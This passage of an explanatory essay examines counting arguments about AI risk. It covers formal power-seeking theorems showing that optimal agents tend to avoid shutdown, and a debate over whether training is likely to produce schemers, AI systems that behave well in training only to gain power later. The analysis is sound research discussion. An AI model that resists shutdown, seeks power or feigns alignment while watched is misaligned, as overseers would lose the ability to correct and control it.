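| One of the four deterministic policies | 1/2 |
| One of the three possible paths | 2/3 |
| A parameter b from −1, 0 and 1; the agent goes right only if b > 0 | 1/3 |
| The same b, with the action labels swapped | 2/3 |

In the top row, each ending is equally likely to have the highest reward, and two of the three lie to the right. There are four policies because a policy specifies an action at both choices, even if the agent never reaches the second. Two of them go left and differ only in what the agent would have done at the second choice. Counting paths merges those two, so the answer is again 2/3. The last two rows are induced priors of a very small policy, and they show that relabelling the outputs can reverse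 the answer.

The 2/3 in the top row also depends on how we describe the endings. If R₁ and R₂ always have the same reward, it drops to 1/2. If right leads to nine endings instead of two, it rises to 9/10. If we divide L into eight endings, such as eight different final screens, it falls to 2/10.

### What the power-seeking theorems count

The best-known formal results generalise the top row of the table. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study Markov decision processes, which are environments with a finite list of states and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. They define the power of a state as the agent's average success from there across many reward functions:

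POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the highest total reward that any policy can collect starting from s, with each reward multiplied by the discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. E is the average over reward functions, and the factor in front puts the result on the scale of a single reward. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and γ is close to 1, a state with one possible ending has power 1/2, the average of one draw. A state with a choice of two endings has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. Going right at the fork therefore counts as seeking power, because it leads to the state with more power.

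The theorems compare a reward function with its rearrangements, which assign the same numbers to the states in a different order. The set of all rearrangements is the function's orbit. Suppose the endings L, R₁ and R₂ have rewards 10, 5 and 0, so that left is best. Swapping the rewards of L and R₁ makes right best. The same swap turns each arrangement that favours left into a distinct one that favours right, so at least half of the orbit favours right, and in this example four of the six arrangements do.

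Turner and colleagues prove that this works whenever the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another. They also show that, for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, at least half of every orbit leads the agent away from any given state where it could stay forever, as long as it can reach another such state. Shutdown is one of these states because it has no exit, so these agents tend to avoid it.

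The result is not true by definition. The paper gives an environment in which one action leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

"Most" in these theorems means most of an orbit, with each rearrangement counted once. Turner and colleagues state this in a footnote and add that people may be more likely to specify some rearrangements than others. They also note that designers try to choose a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that does not reward harmful power-seeking. The theorems cover optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, and trained policies are rarely optimal.

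Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, describes the idea behind such theorems in two steps. First, a wide variety of agents would find power useful, and second, they will therefore pursue it. The counting proof supports only the first step. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds that even the first step has limits, because in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options, and the general tendency then does not help to predict its choice. The tendency is more predictive for agents that could acquire absolute or nearly absolute power.

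Turner later became much more critical. In 2024 he called his two main papers on the subject examples of irrelevant counting arguments, and regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on the theorems. He had come to think that reward in training mainly controls how strongly the algorithm reinforces what the network just did, and that the network need not end up pursuing reward. He still thought the theorems might describe an agent that plans towards goals it represents internally.

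### From optimal policies to trained agents

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. They consider any procedure that takes a parameter setting and returns a choice between outcome sets A and B. The procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B if every setting that leads to A has n rearrangements that lead to B, and no two settings share any of these rearrangements. Each orbit then contains at least n times as many settings that lead to B as lead to A.

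This theorem is very general because it assumes little about where the parameters come from. It applies to the threshold policy at the fork, but gives the opposite result from the one in the title. Only b = 1 sends the agent right, and swapping 1 with 0 or with −1 sends it left, so the policy is twofold retargetable towards shutdown.

Turner and Tadepalli describe a similar reversal in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Suppose the player will die unless its first action is "down". If the parameters assign values to the five actions, four-fifths of the arrangements favour another action, and the player dies. If they assign values to later outcomes, most arrangements favour survival, because far more outcomes are possible for a living player. Turner and Tadepalli consider the version with actions less worrying and less useful in practice. This is reasonable for an agent that plans, but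 it assumes something about what the parameters of a trained agent control.

For learned behaviour, Turner and Tadepalli vary the reward and consider what training would produce. Suppose an algorithm can explore the first room of a game and three more, and the reward depends on the items the player holds at the end. The first room contains a key, and a later room contains a sword. If the player stays in the first room because the key is worth more, swapping the two values makes it leave. DQN, an older algorithm, never gets out of the first room, so swapping rewards cannot make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better algorithms will be more retargetable and therefore more inclined to seek power. They present the extension to real agents as speculative, since it requires that different rewards instil different internal goals.

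Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, take the training data into account. They assume that the agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function, and that training picks this function uniformly at random from all those under which the agent's actions in training were optimal. The agent then enters a new state where it can shut down or continue, and from which it cannot return to any state it saw in training.

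The proof swaps rewards again. The agent receives the reward for shutdown once, but it can collect the reward of some other states repeatedly. At γ = 0.9, a state that the agent can enter immediately and never leave is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times its reward, so shutdown is optimal only if its reward is at least ten times that state's. Swapping the two rewards then makes continuing better. Both states are new, so the swap does not affect the fit to the training data. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or 90% for n = 9.

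The proof requires that rewards are never negative, because stopping early could be the best option if every remaining state had a negative reward. The assumption that rewards are drawn uniformly matters even more, because it makes the rewards of new states independent of the rewards of states the agent already knows. The same assumption, applied to labels instead of rewards, keeps the uniform learner at chance on unseen images. A network that generalized nothing from familiar states to new ones would be useless as an agent for other reasons.

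The theorem allows some departure from uniformity. If a goal that favours shutdown is never more than r times as probable as any of its n rearrangements, the odds in favour of avoiding shutdown are at least n/r to 1. Suppose n is a million and probability halves with each bit of complexity. A goal that favours shutdown and is 20 bits simpler than its rearrangements is then about a million times as probable as each of them, which cancels the advantage. That is small compared with the factor of about 10²⁵ by which even the weakened seven-bit prior favoured its simplest functions. The bias could instead favour the goals that avoid shutdown, and the odds would then be higher than n to 1.

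### Counting schemers and counting memorisers

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) attack a counting argument about scheming that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had set out in a long report. A schemer is an AI system that behaves well in training only because this helps it gain power later. According to the argument, a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to behave well in training. There are thus "more" schemers that do well in training, and other things being equal, we should expect SGD to find one.

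Their main objection is a parody with a false conclusion. In it, a network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. There are therefore "more" overfitting networks, so SGD should find one. As a counterexample, they cite a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 10⁸ pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10 to the power 430 million ways to assign a sum to every pair. Nearly all the assignments that fit the 992 examples are wrong almost everywhere else, but the network generalised.

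Belrose and Pope argue that networks can represent the bad functions. They cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who poisoned networks by rewarding wrong answers, as in the experiment described earlier. The resulting networks had nearly perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below 53%, where guessing would give 50%. They were also close in parameter space to an ordinary network with 98.5% test accuracy.

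Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule of giving equal probability to outcomes when we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule gives different answers depending on how one divides up the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a forum post from May 2026, makes the same point with a classic geometry puzzle about the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The chance is 1/3 if the chord's two endpoints are chosen uniformly on the circle, 1/2 if its midpoint is chosen uniformly along a radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is chosen uniformly inside the circle.

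The parody works against any argument that counts functions. It shows that counting is the wrong measure, but not how probable schemers are under the right one. Belrose and Pope go further and put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. That figure needs support from considerations about what networks are actually biased towards, and they offer several.

One argument that training is unlikely to produce a schemer is that networks prefer functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. The evidence on random networks suggests this argument is weaker than it seems. Take a function of seven bits that returns 0 for every input except one. Only one single-bit flip in 64 changes its output, so its average sensitivity is very low. Describing this function takes only about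 seven bits more than describing the constant function. A rare switch in behaviour therefore carries a penalty roughly equal to the length of the description of its trigger. The description of the cue "nobody is watching and escape would succeed" could be long or short, depending on what the network already represents.

Belrose and Pope's other main argument concerns goals themselves. In the counting argument, an agent has a slot for a goal, which training could fill with anything, and separate machinery that pursues whatever is in the slot. Belrose and Pope think that a goal is usually just a way of summarising behaviour, and that keeping such machinery general is inefficient for a network trained on particular tasks. Even an explicit internal objective might not govern a system in the expected way. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many plans for an operation and picks the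 one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. In their example, generating more plans would produce ones that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than plans for blackmail or hacking.

### What to count instead

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who uses counting arguments in his own case for deceptive AI, agreed that counting functions is unsound, but replied that his arguments had always concerned the different ways of implementing a function, as programs or as parameter settings. In his example, a learner sees points that lie on a line. Many programs continue the line, since one can pad the shortest one with any amount of irrelevant code. Counting functions instead would count the line only once, against a vast number of functions that memorise the points and do something else elsewhere.

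Suppose, for illustration, that each program of l bits has weight 2⁻ˡ and that a 100-bit rule produces 1,000 binary training labels. The rule has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A program that memorises the labels needs 1,000 bits to store them, and it can give any outputs on other inputs. Specifying those outputs takes extra bits, which multiply the number of such programs but divide the weight of each by the same factor, so together they weigh about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Because the rule has far more weight, weighted counting predicts that the learner generalises, and the parody no longer applies.

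The argument for scheming may survive the change, because a schemer does not pay for each label. It works out what its trainers want and supplies it, whatever its own goal is. Let g be the number of bits needed to specify the intended goal, and c the number of extra bits needed for the reasoning that makes a schemer play along. If the rest of the machinery is the same, the well-behaved system has a relative weight of 2⁻ᵍ. The schemers have a combined weight of 2⁻ᶜ, because their goals are free to vary. The odds in favour of a schemer are

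2^(g − c)

More training data does not change these odds, because both kinds of system fit the data. If g = 100, a schemer is about a thousand times more probable when c = 90 and about a thousand times less probable when c = 110. Nobody knows either number to within 20 bits, so the formula can't support a confident conclusion in either direction. The formula also doesn't favor faster systems. Another reply to the essay points out that deception takes extra computation, because the system must keep track of both the truth and its story. A network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of computation for each output.

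Hubinger prefers priors that limit computation, such as one that favours small circuits, and does not defend Solomonoff's prior over programs as a description of real networks. He says that one should use the most realistic prior that still permits reasoning. Belrose answered that this weakens the argument, because the bias of gradient descent need not resemble that of any prior over programs or circuits. Counting algorithms also requires a definite fact about which algorithm a network implements, apart from its weights and the function it computes, and Belrose doubted that there is one.

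As an alternative, Belrose pointed to the Gaussian-process limit of wide networks, which is a form of the induced prior, and to the neural tangent kernel as a way to include training. Hubinger welcomed this as the right kind of counting, but warned that it is hard to connect such low-level properties with something like deception. Belrose replied that Hubinger should then produce the argument, because Belrose had not seen one anywhere. Both accept that the measure should come from the network, but neither had derived a probability of scheming from it. Turner similarly concluded that a repaired argument would have to compare volumes of parameter space, which he considered much harder than counting functions.

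Carlsmith's position depends less on any particular measure. He is most convinced by a "hazy" version of the counting argument, in which there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer and we do not know what training selects for. He therefore thinks scheming deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. He admits that this is not especially principled. He welcomed the attempt to refute the counting argument, said that the theoretical arguments had received too little scrutiny, and looked mainly to experiments for better evidence.

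Belrose and Pope reply that people once found a hazy argument for overfitting just as persuasive, and that a large body of evidence has since refuted it. But a test set exposes a network that has memorised its training data, whereas a successful schemer would also do well on the test set. Good test accuracy is therefore strong evidence against overfitting but much weaker evidence against scheming. Carlsmith's uncertainty seems justified, although "substantial weight" is too vague to distinguish 1% from 50%.

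Carlsmith also discusses the argument that a bias towards simplicity might favour schemers, because a schemer can have a very simple goal, while a system that wants what its designers want needs a complicated one. Belrose and Pope object that the argument is circular if "simple" just means "probable", and that if it means something else, proponents have to show that networks favour that kind of simplicity. This is a good objection, close to Sterkenburg's point that every prior favours simplicity in some language.

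Their second parody is that an overfitting network could be constant outside its training set, which is simpler than generalising. This is less successful, because the relevant quantity is the complexity of the whole function. For the addition task, memorising 992 sums at about 14.3 bits each takes some 14,000 bits, while a program for addition is far shorter. The comparison that matters for scheming is likewise between whole systems, so it also depends on the unknown g and c.

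### Does the induced prior settle the dispute?

The induced prior is a better starting point than a uniform measure over functions, but it does not transfer easily to arguments about goals.

The prior assigns probabilities to functions from inputs to outputs, and different goals can produce the same function. At the fork, an agent that goes right and chooses R₁ may rank the endings R₁, L, R₂ or R₁, R₂, L. The prior gives the probability of that behaviour but doesn't determine how to divide it between the two rankings. The rankings would lead to different choices if R₁ became unavailable, but they produce the same function in an experiment that never includes this situation. The problem is worse for a schemer, which by definition matches a well-behaved system on everything its trainers check.

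One could instead suppose that part of the network scores outcomes and that the agent pursues the outcome with the highest score. The results on wide random networks then apply to the scores, which have a joint Gaussian distribution with higher correlations between similar inputs. Suppose the three endings of the fork have scores with mean 0 and equal variance. The chance that L has the highest score is

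1/4 + arcsin(c) / 2π

where c is now the correlation between the differences L − R₁ and L − R₂.

| Which endings look similar to the network | Chance of going right |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| R₁ and R₂, with correlation 0.8 | 57% |
| L and R₁, with correlation 0.8 | 71% |

When R₁ and R₂ look alike, having both adds little to having one. With 100 endings on the right and a correlation of 0.8 between the rewards of any two of them, the chance of going right is about 80%, compared with 99% if the rewards were independent. Unlike the power-seeking theorems, this prior does not treat states as interchangeable. In this example it weakens the preference for more options but does not remove it. The size of the effect depends on the architecture, the size of the weights and how the inputs encode the endings.

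The prior describes random parameters, whereas developers usually start reinforcement learning for language models from a network that they have already trained to predict text. The relevant starting distribution is then whatever that earlier training produced. Belrose and Pope note that a common form of this reinforcement learning, which penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, amounts to Bayesian inference with the pretrained model as the prior. In the ideal case, the trained probability of an output y is

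π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀ is the pretrained policy, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the pretrained policy goes left 90% of the time and reaches R₁ and R₂ 5% of the time each. Training rewards R₁ with 1 and the other endings with 0. With β = 0.5, the weight of R₁ grows by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4, and the trained policy goes right only 32% of the time, although going right is optimal. A count of reward functions for which right is optimal would miss this. So would the prior of the untrained network, unless it also predicted what pretraining does.

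Even without pretraining, gradient descent can add its own bias, and nothing suggests that agents would lack the gap found between random and trained image classifiers.

One reply to the forum post on counting arguments tries to avoid these difficulties by imagining an enormous transformer and all possible settings of its weights. The reply argues that only a vanishing fraction of the settings that produce a superintelligent system would make it friendly to people. The post's author responds that, of all DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs readily. The author still grants that counting provides some evidence, but thinks it should get less weight the further the measure is from real training. The claim about friendliness may well be true of a randomly drawn superintelligence, but it is weak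 evidence about training, because networks that classify photographs correctly are also a vanishing fraction of all networks, and SGD finds them routinely.

### Evidence from reinforcement learning

*SimBa* (2024) introduces a network architecture for deep reinforcement learning agents. It measures the simplicity of untrained networks with the Fourier method of Teney and colleagues, averaging over 100 random initialisations. Residual connections and layer normalisation each made the untrained networks' functions simpler, and combining them had a stronger effect than either alone. On difficult control tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs, architectures with higher simplicity scores earned higher rewards.

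This extends the link between a simple prior and good performance from classifiers to agents. The evidence is correlational, though, and residual connections and layer normalisation also make networks easier to train. The score measures how smoothly the outputs vary, not the probability of any particular policy, and an agent can pursue a good or a bad goal smoothly.

An experiment with the video game CoinRun gives more direct evidence about which goal an agent learns in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels that always had a coin at the right end. As Krakovna and Kramar explain, both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" fit that training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

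If a reward function were drawn uniformly from all those that fit, its rewards in the new levels would be arbitrary, and we would have no reason to expect the agent to run to the end. The agent instead followed a simple rule that carried over to new levels, though not the rule its designers intended. According to a later review posted with Belrose and Pope's essay, placing the coin at random in just a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem. The reviewer notes that an astronomical number of strange policies would also have fitted those extra levels, and that training did not produce one of them.

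The CoinRun result is evidence against uniform measures over goals, just as ordinary test accuracy is evidence against uniform measures over functions. It fits a preference for simple rules, but it can't show whether that preference comes from the induced prior or from gradient descent. The agent was also small and had no understanding of its own training, so the result doesn't test the argument that a capable schemer would fit the training data whatever its goal.

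Neither *SimBa* nor the CoinRun experiment directly measures the induced prior over policies. For a small game, researchers could use Guess and Check to collect random policy networks that earn full reward in the training levels, then record how many avoid shutdown in a new level. Repeating the experiment with networks trained by gradient descent would show how training changes that proportion, and changing how the screen is encoded would show how much the result depends on the encoding. The experiment would still only give a distribution over behaviour in that game, which is not enough to derive a probability of scheming.
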